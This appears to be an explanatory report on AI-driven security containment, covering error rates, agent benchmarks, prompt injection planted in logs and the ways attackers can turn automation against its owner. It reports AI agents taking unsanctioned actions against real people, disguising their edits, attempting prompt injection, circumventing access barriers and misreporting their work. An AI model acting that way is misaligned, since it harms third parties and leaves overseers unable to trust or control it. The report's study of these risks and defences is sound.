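About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of its shops with face recognition were in areas where they weren't. This choice of shops would have exposed Black, Asian and Latino customers to more false accusations even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

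The cost of each mistake can matter more than either. Compare the office door with an invented delivery company that checks 10,000 couriers once a day:

| | Office door | Delivery app |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per day | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 0.5%, or 100 | 0.1%, or 10 |
| Time to repair | 3 minutes | 4 days |
| Cost of each refusal | $1.50 in wages | $400 in lost earnings |
| Total cost per day | $150 | $4,000 |
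| Who pays | The employer | The courier |

The delivery app's identity check is five times as accurate as the office door's, but its mistakes cost about 27 times as much. The office has a reason to improve its check, because it pays its staff while they wait outside. The delivery company loses very little when it locks out a courier, since another courier takes the order.

Suppose the company could cut the repair time from four days to one by spending an extra $50 on each case. That would cost it $500 a day and save its couriers $3,000 a day. A company that considers only its own costs would not do this. If it had to repay couriers for the days they lost, the faster repairs would save it $2,500 a day. The earlier calculation of whether software should act at once or ask first has the same weakness, because a company can understate *C*, the cost of a false containment, by leaving out other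 people's losses.

In Jharkhand, households bore much of the loss from a state crackdown meant to protect them. Drèze and his colleagues calculate that 49% of the grain the state withheld from shops came out of households' rations, and shopkeepers absorbed the rest.

Operators can also identify the people these errors affect most often. Within a week, the office door's log would show that the same 50 employees account for half of the false refusals, and the operator could retake their photographs in an afternoon. Rite Aid could have done something similar with the photo from the Bronx. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts that photo triggered, but every recorded outcome was a bad match.

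## How reliably AI judges and contains incidents

Impostors are rare at an office door, and attacks are even rarer among events on a computer network. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detectors are limited mainly by how well they suppress false alarms, not by how well they recognise attacks.

### Twenty events in a million

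Suppose a company's systems record one million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 20 of them are part of attacks. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises about 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is about 2%.

Catching the last 1% of malicious events would barely change this. Only a much lower false alarm rate helps.

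| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 in 10,000,000 | 0.2 | 99% |

To reach 99% precision, the level Microsoft claims for its automatic containment, this detector could raise only one false alarm every five days.

### Combining alarms

No detector needs to be that good if the software combines several signals before it acts. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently. Both will flag the same harmless event about once in a million events, or once a day. They will still both flag nearly all malicious events, so about 95% of the alarms they both raise will be real.

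Much of that gain disappears if the detectors make the same mistakes. If the second repeats 10% of the first's false alarms, 100 a day remain and precision drops to 16%; if it repeats half, precision drops to 4%. Two products that both flag logins from new countries will both raise an alarm when a payroll clerk logs in from a holiday abroad. A badge record showing her in the office while her account logs in from abroad is much better evidence, because a holiday can't explain it.

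Software can also group events into incidents. Suppose the million events come from 10,000 accounts with 100 events each, and intruders are using two of them, with ten malicious events in each. The software opens an incident only when an account has at least three alarms in a day. If the 1,000 false alarms fall at random, only one or two innocent accounts will reach three. The software finds both compromised accounts, and its precision is about 57%.

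But false alarms tend to come in runs from the same person. If the same 1,000 false alarms come from 100 people who are travelling or have new laptops, at ten alarms each, the software opens 100 false incidents and its precision falls back to 2%.

An AI agent might do better by looking for the flight booking that explains the run. Researchers have tested such agents on answering questions about a known attack, judging whether an alert is real, proposing a response and carrying one out. An agent that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at the next, for example by correctly identifying the attacker's internet address and then isolating the wrong laptop.

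### Questions about a ski company

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can investigate attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate security products. The researchers simulated eight attacks based on real ones and used a language model to write questions about them. The test contains 589 of these questions. Each describes an alert and asks for a related fact, such as the identifier of an account the attacker used. The model being tested has up to 25 steps to search 57 tables of logs and answer.

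A correct answer earns 1 point. An agent that answers incorrectly can still earn 0.4 for finding the last clue before the answer, 0.16 for the clue before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. The older GPT-4o scored 0.293. Earlier, in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported a top score of 56.2%, by GPT-5. Newer models may score higher.

Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.606 includes partial credit, so it didn't necessarily answer 61% of the questions correctly. It averaged 0.825 on a hijacked business email account, which resembles the payroll clerk's case, but 0.491 on a longer intrusion that began with a phishing link.

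The main results give one average per model, so they don't show how much a score would change if the model tried again. In a separate test, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.354 to 0.563 when the researchers gave it up to three attempts and kept the best one. But choosing the best attempt required the answer key, which a security team investigating a real attack doesn't have.

The logs also contained alerts from existing detection tools, which helped the agents. When the researchers removed those alerts, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. More importantly for automatic containment, every question is about an attack, so an agent would lose no points for treating everything as an attack.

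CyberSOCEval, another benchmark from 2025, tests AI on analyzing malware and reports about attackers, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). Microsoft has criticized CyberSOCEval for not fully capturing work with live, noisy data, Verdict reports. Microsoft has a rival benchmark to promote, but the criticism seems fair if the aim is to predict how an agent would handle an incident. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces a test closer to incident handling, in which an agent must dismiss or escalate alerts about both attacks and harmless activity.

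### Searching without a hint

Agents do much worse when nobody tells them where to look. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether five models could find the malicious events in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no model found them all in any run.

The researchers consider a model fit for unsupervised work if it finds at least half of the malicious events in each of 13 categories of attacker behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level in five categories, and the other four models reached it in none.

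The 3.8% figure probably understates how well the models would perform in practice. One attack can leave hundreds of log records, and an analyst who finds a few may know enough to disable the right account. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants an agent to replace both detection tools and the analysts who read their alerts.

An agent that finds only part of an attack may also contain only part of it. If an intruder controls two accounts and the agent finds one, disabling it may only warn the intruder to switch to the other. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an attack agents can reconstruct, using 370 cases based on 56 attacks. The cases varied in which logs were available, since real organisations keep some records only briefly and never collect others.

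Across eleven models, the agents gathered enough evidence to prove 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the available logs could prove, but the records they cited in their reports proved only 25.0%. A person who approves containment based on such a report would therefore see proof of about a quarter of those actions.

### The same alert, 800 times

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, studied how models decide whether an alert is real, which comes before containment. They invented an alert with only the text "Suspicious behaviour" and gave the models half an hour of web server logs. One set of logs came from a period when someone was attacking the server, partly by guessing passwords, and the other from a quiet period.

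In each investigation, the model chose searches to run on the logs, summarised the results, and then classified the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain. It could ask for one more round of searches. Four models each investigated each set of logs 100 times.

| Model | Attack called malicious | Attack called benign | Quiet period called benign | Quiet period called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
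| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 1% |

The models called the remaining cases uncertain. Without the searches, the models saw only the alert and a short overview of the logs, and none of them ever called the attack malicious.

GPT-5-mini made no outright mistakes, but it labeled the quiet period uncertain every time. If it did the same with all harmless alerts, people would still have to investigate every one.

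The models' average results look promising when applied to the detector from the start of this section, which raises 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day. At these rates, the models would classify about 18 of the real attacks and five of the false alarms as malicious, for a precision of about 79%. They would wrongly dismiss a malicious event about once every three days and leave about 430 harmless alerts a day for people to check. At ten minutes per alert, those checks would take nine eight-hour shifts.

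Those rates probably wouldn't hold across a thousand different alerts. The 800 runs used only two sets of logs, so they show how consistently each model judges the same evidence but not how well it judges new cases. A model that handles one quiet half-hour correctly 100 times could still misjudge a business trip every time. The models were also small and cheap, so the results may understate what the best current models can do.

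*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that looks for intruders moving between computers and needs evidence from at least two sources to reach a verdict. In a test on eight days of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that weren't in its training data, the system caught 87% of the attacks with 91% precision.

The paper doesn't give the proportion of attacks among the test cases. Precision depends heavily on that proportion, so a buyer can't tell what precision to expect in practice. If half of the test cases were attacks, those results would imply a false alarm rate of about 9%, and the same system would have a precision of only about 17% in a queue where 2% of alerts were real. If only 2% of the test cases were attacks, precision in that queue would stay at 91%.

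### Plans on paper

Some researchers have also asked AI to plan the response to an incident. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) trained a fairly small language model on 50,000 examples to track six goals: containing the attack, assessing its scope, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, strengthening the system and restoring service.

At each step, the model proposes three actions and simulates several ways the recovery could go after each one. It chooses the action that seems to lead to the fastest recovery. It also predicts the alerts that should follow, and if the actual alerts differ, GPT-5.2 suggests a new theory of what the attacker is doing.

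The researchers tested the system on incident logs from four public datasets, with five repetitions. They report that its plans led to recovery up to 23% faster than those of larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. But the system didn't restore a real network, and the researchers measured recovery time in actions rather than minutes. Each action counted as one unit of time, or two if GPT-5.2 judged it unnecessary, and a plan that never reached full recovery counted as 20.

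This scoring leaves out most of the harm a false containment can do. Disconnecting a payroll server and saving a copy of its logs each count as one unit, though only the first could stop everyone's pay. The scores also depend on GPT-5.2's judgement of which actions were unnecessary.

The paper also reports that the system was worse at predicting false alarms, the alerts that appear during normal activity, than alerts that accompany the most common kinds of attack in the data. The researchers say this is because false alarms follow no pattern.

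The system also took an average of 20 minutes to write a five-action plan. CrowdStrike reports that criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move to a second machine, so planning would leave about nine minutes to detect the attack and carry out the containment.

*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a much faster planner, which took about half a second in a small demonstration. In its example, a finance employee's account requests access to a database server it has never used. GPT-4 suggests two kinds of attack and one innocent explanation, a configuration mistake. The software checks each against a map of the network and rejects the innocent explanation because it finds no service or task associated with the employee.

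That reasoning is risky because records are often incomplete, and a legitimate change that nobody recorded could look exactly like an attacker's. The check can show only that an attacker could have reached the server.

The software then scores each possible response as 0.7 times its containment value minus 0.3 times its business impact. Isolating the employee's computer scores 0.599 and disabling her account scores 0.498, so isolation ranks first. The formula doesn't include the probability that the alert is real, so isolation would get the same score whether that probability was 10% or 90%, although at 10% it would usually be a mistake.

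### Thirteen attacks out of eighteen

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) let AI agents act on their own decisions, though on an emulated company network with no real employees. The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack. One agent looked for connections to the attacker's control server, and another for stolen data leaving the network. In each trial, one of them could block network traffic.

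The agents couldn't change the network directly. They had to submit a report in a fixed format, and conventional code checked that the report was complete and that the action it requested was permitted. The researchers also checked afterwards that the target of each block appeared in the evidence the agent had seen, but the software didn't yet enforce this.

The agents stopped the attack in 13 of 18 trials. In those trials, the attacker infected one machine and stole nothing. The agents blocked the attack 26 to 76 seconds after they started work, not counting the time needed to detect it. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

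GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o-mini in two. In four of the five failures, the model wrote an analysis but didn't end with a report in the required format, so the software did nothing. In the fifth, the agent submitted a valid report that it had not confirmed any malware.

Six successes are encouraging but don't show high reliability. A model with a 61% success rate would still succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time. The trials also repeated one attack scenario, so they don't show how GPT-5.2 would handle a different one.

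Every block the agent made hit the right target. In one trial, the company's monitoring tools and the attacker's program were sending traffic to the same address. The agent blocked only the attacker's connection, whereas blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring too.

However, an attack was under way in every trial, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would block something on an ordinary day, when nearly all alerts are false. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge this and call for trials with harmless traffic. Such trials could show whether GPT-5.2's perfect record reflects good judgement or a readiness to block whatever looks suspicious.

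### Evidence from real organisations

Microsoft ran early studies of Security Copilot, an assistant that summarises incidents and suggests responses. In a randomised trial that Microsoft reported in 2024, experienced analysts in a test environment worked 22% faster with Copilot and were 7% more accurate. Later that year, Microsoft's Bono and Xu found that organisations using Copilot in live operations resolved incidents about 30% faster. That study wasn't randomised, so those organisations may have been improving anyway.

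Both studies are old by AI standards, and both measured people working with an assistant. They support giving analysts better tools, but they can't show what would happen without analysts.

The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a 2026 pilot in which teams from nine government organisations used newer AI models to search their published code for security flaws. They identified 407 in a month, some of which they already knew about, and fixed all the critical ones. The organisations paid £13,000 for the use of the models, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time.

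One flaw let an outsider run code on a government system by posting a specially written comment on a proposed software change. The models could also follow a weakness from one service into another, which traditional scanning tools can't do.

The pilot is good evidence that AI can find flaws before attackers exploit them. It provides little evidence about containment, because a mistaken finding wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't lock anyone out. People also checked the important findings. The agents reported possible flaws far faster than staff could verify them, so teams had to filter out the weaker ones first. The government's account doesn't include the number of false findings, so it is unclear how often the models were wrong even at this task.

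### The missing error rate

None of these studies measures how often AI wrongly contains a legitimate user or healthy machine on a live network. The closest figure is Microsoft's own standard for its attack disruption feature, which is at least 99% precision across its customers as a whole.

A customer's own experience could be very different from the overall figure. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, and each suffers one false containment a year. Attackers target only 100 of them, and the software correctly contains 990 attacks a year at each of those. Overall, 99,000 of 100,000 containments are correct, so the vendor can truthfully claim 99% precision, even though every containment at the other 900 customers is false.

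The vendor may also not hear about all of the software's mistakes. If staff at a small company restore a wrongly contained laptop without reporting the error, the vendor may count the containment as correct. If customers report only half of all false containments, an apparent precision of 99% is really 98%.

A confidence threshold is weaker evidence than a precision figure, because software that is 99% confident may be right much less often. Neither measures missed attacks or how long legitimate users were locked out.

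### What a convincing trial would measure

A good trial would compare automatic containment with containment that an analyst has to approve. It would measure missed attacks, false containments, downtime and the time needed to undo mistakes.

Missed attacks are the hardest to count. Security testers can stage attacks without warning the defenders, or analysts can recheck a random sample of the alerts that the software dismissed. Rechecking takes a lot of work. If one dismissed alert in 2,000 is real, an analyst who rechecks 100 a day will find a real one about every 20 days. Staged attacks produce results faster, though they may be easier to spot than real ones.

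To count false containments, investigators independent of the vendor should contact the people affected and find out what happened. Ideally, the investigators wouldn't know whether software or an analyst had made the decision. They should report false containments per 1,000 employees as well as precision, since a company that is rarely attacked could have low precision but very few false containments.

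Downtime should include the work lost by everyone who depends on a machine, not only by its user. Reporting only the average or median time to undo a mistake could hide the worst cases. Suppose staff restore 95 of 100 wrongly isolated laptops in ten minutes each and the other five in two days each. The median is ten minutes, but those five laptops account for about 94% of the lost time.

A trial that randomly assigns individual alerts to software or analysts could give misleading results. If the software isolates one infected laptop, it may prevent the attack from reaching a laptop in the analysts' group, making the analysts look better than they are. Randomly assigning whole offices or companies would reduce this risk. The software should also stay the same throughout the trial, or the organisers should report results separately for each version.

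Such a trial would need many companies. As with the 300 closed ports, 300 correct containments in a row would only suggest that fewer than about 1% are false, and a company with one containment a week would take almost six years to reach 300. Vendors already have records from all their customers, so a quicker first step would be for them to let outside researchers contact a random sample of the people their software has locked out.

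## Whether attackers can turn the automated system against its owner

An error rate measured on ordinary inputs poorly predicts how often a system will fail against someone who looks for its errors. If a detector misses 1% of malicious programs, an attacker who picks one at random gets past it one time in 100. An attacker with his own copy of the detector can test programs until he finds one it misses, then use only that one and succeed close to 100% of the time against the same detector.

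Attackers can exploit automated security in roughly three ways. They can forge what a camera or other sensor picks up, plant instructions in text that an AI agent reads, or cause the system to lock out the people it is meant to protect.

### A face made for the camera

A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 measures how often the system mistakes a stranger for an employee because they look alike, not how often a deliberate forgery fools it. The simplest forgeries are physical, such as a printed photo, a phone playing a video, or a moulded mask. Deepfake software can also generate a moving face that turns its head on request. In an injection attack, the forger bypasses the camera and feeds a video directly to the software as if it were live.

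The face matcher is little help against any of these, because it measures how closely a face resembles the one on file, and a good forgery resembles it closely. Many systems therefore add a detector that looks for signs of a live person, such as depth, skin texture and natural movement. Like the matcher, it can wrongly accept a forgery or reject a live face.

In 2023, NIST tested 82 of these detectors on nine kinds of physical forgery and disguise. Some caught two or three kinds, but none caught all nine. Forgeries and detectors have changed since then, so the results are a poor guide to products on sale now. Buyers should still ask for a separate result for each kind of forgery. If a detector stops 99% of photos, 98% of replayed videos and 60% of masks, its average is about 86%, but an attacker who knows its weakness will use a mask and has a 78% chance of getting in with three independent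 tries.

Injected video is mainly a problem when the attacker controls the device. At an office door, he would have to tamper with the company's camera in its own lobby, but when a delivery app asks for a selfie, he is holding the phone. The app then needs evidence that the picture came from a real camera, because a fake may look perfect. A guard would probably notice a visitor holding a phone up to the door camera, but would have no way of seeing that a video had been injected.

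### Instructions in the evidence

AI agents that read text have a different weakness, in that they can fail to separate their operator's commands from the material they are supposed to process. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this instruction boundary collapse. Prompt injection exploits it by hiding a command in the material.

Security agents are especially exposed to manipulation because intruders write some of the evidence. A web server records the addresses a visitor requests, the usernames tried and the browser name sent with each request. An attacker can put any text in those fields, and an agent investigating the attack will read it.

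Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini 120 malicious log records with text planted in them. The model had to label each record, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers tried four types of planted text and several defences. The table gives the success rate of whichever type worked best.

| Task | What the attacker wanted | No defence | Strictest defence |
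|---|---|---|---|
| Label the record | The label "benign" | 68% | 33% |
| Summarise it | A summary that hides or plays down the attack | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | Advice to do nothing | 39% | 20% |

The best-known attack, a plain order to ignore earlier instructions, never worked on the labelling task, although the researchers' simulation, based on older studies, had predicted that it would work 92% of the time. False claims of authority and text that imitated the system's own formatting worked much more often. A company that tested only the best-known attack could have wrongly concluded that its agent was safe.

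Adding defences didn't always help. Telling the model to treat the contents of each field as untrusted data cut the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15% on the labelling task. Adding a second defence, which restricted the model to a fixed set of answers, raised the rate to 33%.

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt because they can mislead by leaving things out. In the condition with a 96% success rate, the model never explicitly labelled an attack benign. A program that checked its output for false "benign" labels would have missed all of these failures, and an analyst who read only the summary might have missed them too.

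GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, the logs were synthetic, and the model couldn't take any action. The results show that the attack is practical, but they probably overstate how often it would fool a leading model today.

### Fifteen tries

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack 13 models, most of them released in 2025, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts. A successful attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, attackers had to get an assistant sorting email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

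About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants didn't seem to be running out of weaknesses to exploit. But they had advantages that a real intruder would often lack: they could read the agent's conversation beforehand, knew exactly which action to aim for, and saw how the agent replied.

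The success rate per attempt also depends heavily on the attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, using unusually strong attacks. A single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the rate in the competition. The attacker succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

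Newer models resist much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces these results:

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also shows progress. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sources give different scores for Sol, so their results can't be used to rank Astra against Claude Opus 5.

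If Sol's 15 attempts were independent, a 3.1% chance of success on each would give about a 38% chance of at least one success, not 20%. The difference is probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail easily. An organisation whose set-up resembles a weak scenario faces a much higher risk than average.

OpenAI's test also used 1,810 attacks collected in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so someone searching for weaknesses in Astra itself might do better. And 15 attempts is a small number for an intruder who can send thousands of requests to a public website, although he usually can't see which ones fooled the agent.

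Schneier thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader of his post replied that the paper he relies on is about a different kind of attack, and that models built differently might keep instructions and data apart. Either way, a company choosing an agent today has to assume that some planted instructions will work.

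### Powers the agent doesn't have

The stronger defence is to limit what the agent can do, whatever instructions it receives. Suppose an agent running overnight can end login sessions and isolate ordinary laptops, but its account has no permission to delete logs, disable administrators or send email outside the company. If an intruder plants an instruction to delete the logs and the agent follows it, the deletion fails. The limit has to be in conventional code outside the model, like the code that checked each block in the PocketAgents experiment. If it were only written into the agent's instructions, planted text could contradict it.

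A company can also have one model read the untrusted logs and a separate program decide how to respond. The model can return only a short verdict, such as "suspicious login, account 4417", and the second program never sees the logs. An intruder can still corrupt the verdict but can't dictate the response.

These limits don't work when the intruder wants the agent to do nothing, because the agent can dismiss a real alert without using any forbidden power. One remedy is to let the model raise an alert's priority but never close an alert that another detector rated as serious. Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend preventing a model from advising inaction unless a machine can check the supporting evidence. People then have to read more of the serious alerts, which is tolerable only if other detectors don't rate too many alerts as serious.

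### Making the defender do the damage

An attacker may also exploit the system's intended behavior. Many login systems disable an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a finance manager's username can lock her out shortly before a payment run. The attacker could do the same to the analyst on call before starting the main attack.

Attackers can also trigger false alerts in more sophisticated detectors if they can imitate the signs of an intrusion. In the earlier cost comparison, isolating a laptop immediately was cheaper than asking a person whenever more than about 1.1% of alerts were real. That comparison took the share of real alerts as given, but an attacker can change it. Suppose ten laptops are infected and an attacker triggers false alerts on another 500. About 2% of the alerts are real, so the software isolates all 510 laptops. Isolating the 500 uninfected laptops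 costs $100,000 at $200 each, and probably more because it happens all at once.

Limits on automatic actions help, although an attacker can deliberately trigger enough actions to reach them. A narrower response is often better. After several wrong passwords, a login system can slow down or block the guessing device while still letting the manager in from her usual laptop. If her laptop is the suspicious device, the system can require stronger proof of identity before it disables anything. The company also needs emergency access for its responders that the same software can't block.

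A human approver offers some protection, since she may question why 500 laptops all appeared to become infected in the same minute. But a flood of convincing alerts can overwhelm her too, and people have other weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

### A call to the help desk

In April 2025, intruders disrupted several British retailers, including Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. They reportedly posed as employees and persuaded help-desk staff to reset their access. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and estimated that the attack would cost it about £300 million in operating profit. Its chairman told MPs that the intruders had used sophisticated impersonation involving a third party, but the full details never became public.

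An automated process would almost certainly have refused the caller if it required the employee's registered phone or a physical security key. Charm and social pressure don't work on a program that accepts only cryptographic proof. If the process asked only for a date of birth and a staff number, a well-prepared impostor would have passed, perhaps for dozens of accounts in one night. A help desk run by a conversational AI could be even worse if callers could talk it into making exceptions.

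The strict process also locks out an employee who has lost her phone, because she can't produce it any more than an impostor can. The company has to offer her another way in, and attackers will target that. Suppose it gets 20 genuine requests a day from people who have lost everything they use to log in, and one fraudulent request a month. If it refuses them all, it turns away about 600 employees a month to stop one impostor.

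A help desk can be strict without being automated. It could call employees back on the number in the staff directory, ask a manager who knows them to confirm their identity, or make them come to an office. The agent on the phone would be unable to skip these steps, however distressed or senior the caller sounded. The comparison therefore supports limiting agents' discretion with firm rules more clearly than it supports replacing them with software.

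### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

People sometimes resist pressure from attackers. In July 2026, the volunteer who maintained a piece of public software refused to accept a malicious change, even though several accounts with identities invented by an AI agent urged him to approve it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was running the agent. Its *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

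Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. In the most serious case, an agent tried to solve its challenge by getting malicious code into the public project. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding tools to read, so it was attempting prompt injection as well as being a possible target of it. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

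AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The maintainer looked at the code itself instead of relying on what the other accounts said about it, which came from the attacker.

The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, and in one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates shouldn't be applied to other settings. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. However, some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

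It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes. A company would have to guard against both an agent that mistakes real people for part of an exercise and one that knowingly attacks them.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include tasks closer to ordinary office work. In one, an agent runs into a barrier it should respect, such as a message denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and the test left out safeguards that would probably have stopped many of these attempts.

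Another test measured harmful mistakes in workplace applications, with and without written instructions about when to ask the user for approval. The instructions cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra leaked data at about the same rate without the instructions (4.3%) as with them (4.5%). OpenAI designed the tasks to invite mistakes, so the rates in normal use should be lower. But both agents still made some unauthorised transactions when instructed to ask, whereas a payment system that requires a second person's approval can't pay without it.

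Astra looks safer than Sol on some, but not all, of these tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks reach their victims through software they trust, as the agent in July tried to do. A model can evidently get better at respecting one kind of limit while getting worse at respecting another. OpenAI cautions that a test with no failures doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

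In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it carried on without asking for permission or misreported what it had done. Mint reports that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Neither account gives a failure rate.

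Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

None of these tests measures how often an agent assigned to contain intrusions would exceed its authority. AISI's agents were trying to attack something with safeguards switched off, while a defensive agent would have a narrower job and more supervision. The tests do show that an agent may try to get around a refusal. This is worrying because an agent with security privileges has more ways to do so. For example, if it is told to isolate a server but lacks permission, it may be able to find an administrator's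 password in the files it is investigating.

A company shouldn't rely on the agent to decline such opportunities. It can keep powerful credentials out of the agent's reach and record the agent's actions where the agent can't edit them. These are largely the same limits that protect against planted instructions, since they work whether the idea came from an intruder or the agent.

### Two checks that fail differently

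Different tricks work on people and software. A false story about a lost phone can fool a help-desk worker but not a system that requires a security key. A line that an attacker plants in a log can mislead a language model but would look odd to an analyst who read it. Using both people and software should therefore be safer than using either alone.

Suppose software misses 10% of attacks and an analyst misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 2% of attacks get past both. But if the analyst sees only the software's summary, and the summary omits what the software missed, nearly 10% get through, so the analyst adds almost no protection.

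A second AI model may add less protection than it seems to, even if it comes from another developer. Dziemian and colleagues found that some attack strategies worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against models from several developers. A badge record or a phone call is a more independent check.

The company also has to decide what happens when the two checks disagree. Requiring both to approve an entry makes it harder to break in, but easier to provoke a lockout:

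| Rule for letting someone in | To break in, an attacker must fool | To lock her out, an attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks must approve | Both | Either one |
| One approval is enough | Either one | Both |

The first rule suits a payment system, where a thief does more damage than an hour's delay. The second may suit the door of a hospital ward, where staff need to reach patients quickly.

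Whichever rule the company chooses, the second check needs its own source of information. An analyst reviewing a suspicious login should be able to open the original records as well as the agent's summary of them. If she phones the payroll clerk, she should take the number from the staff directory, because an intruder may have supplied the one in the ticket.

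## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

An analyst who can open the original records may still approve a bad recommendation. Her approval makes an organisation safer only if she has enough time, information and skill to spot the software's mistakes, has the authority to overrule it, and is right often enough when she does. Researchers have tested some of these conditions, mostly with tasks involving faces and emails.

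### Missed errors and wrongful overrides

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads reviewers to miss errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI models that check code for flaws, summarises research showing that people follow incorrect advice and overlook problems the machine didn't flag. Frequent false alarms make people stop relying on the machine, even when it is right.

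Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions. She fixes 80 mistakes and adds 45, so the number of wrong decisions drops from 100 to 65. If a newer version gets only ten decisions wrong, the same reviewer fixes eight and adds about 50, so the number rises from ten to about 52.

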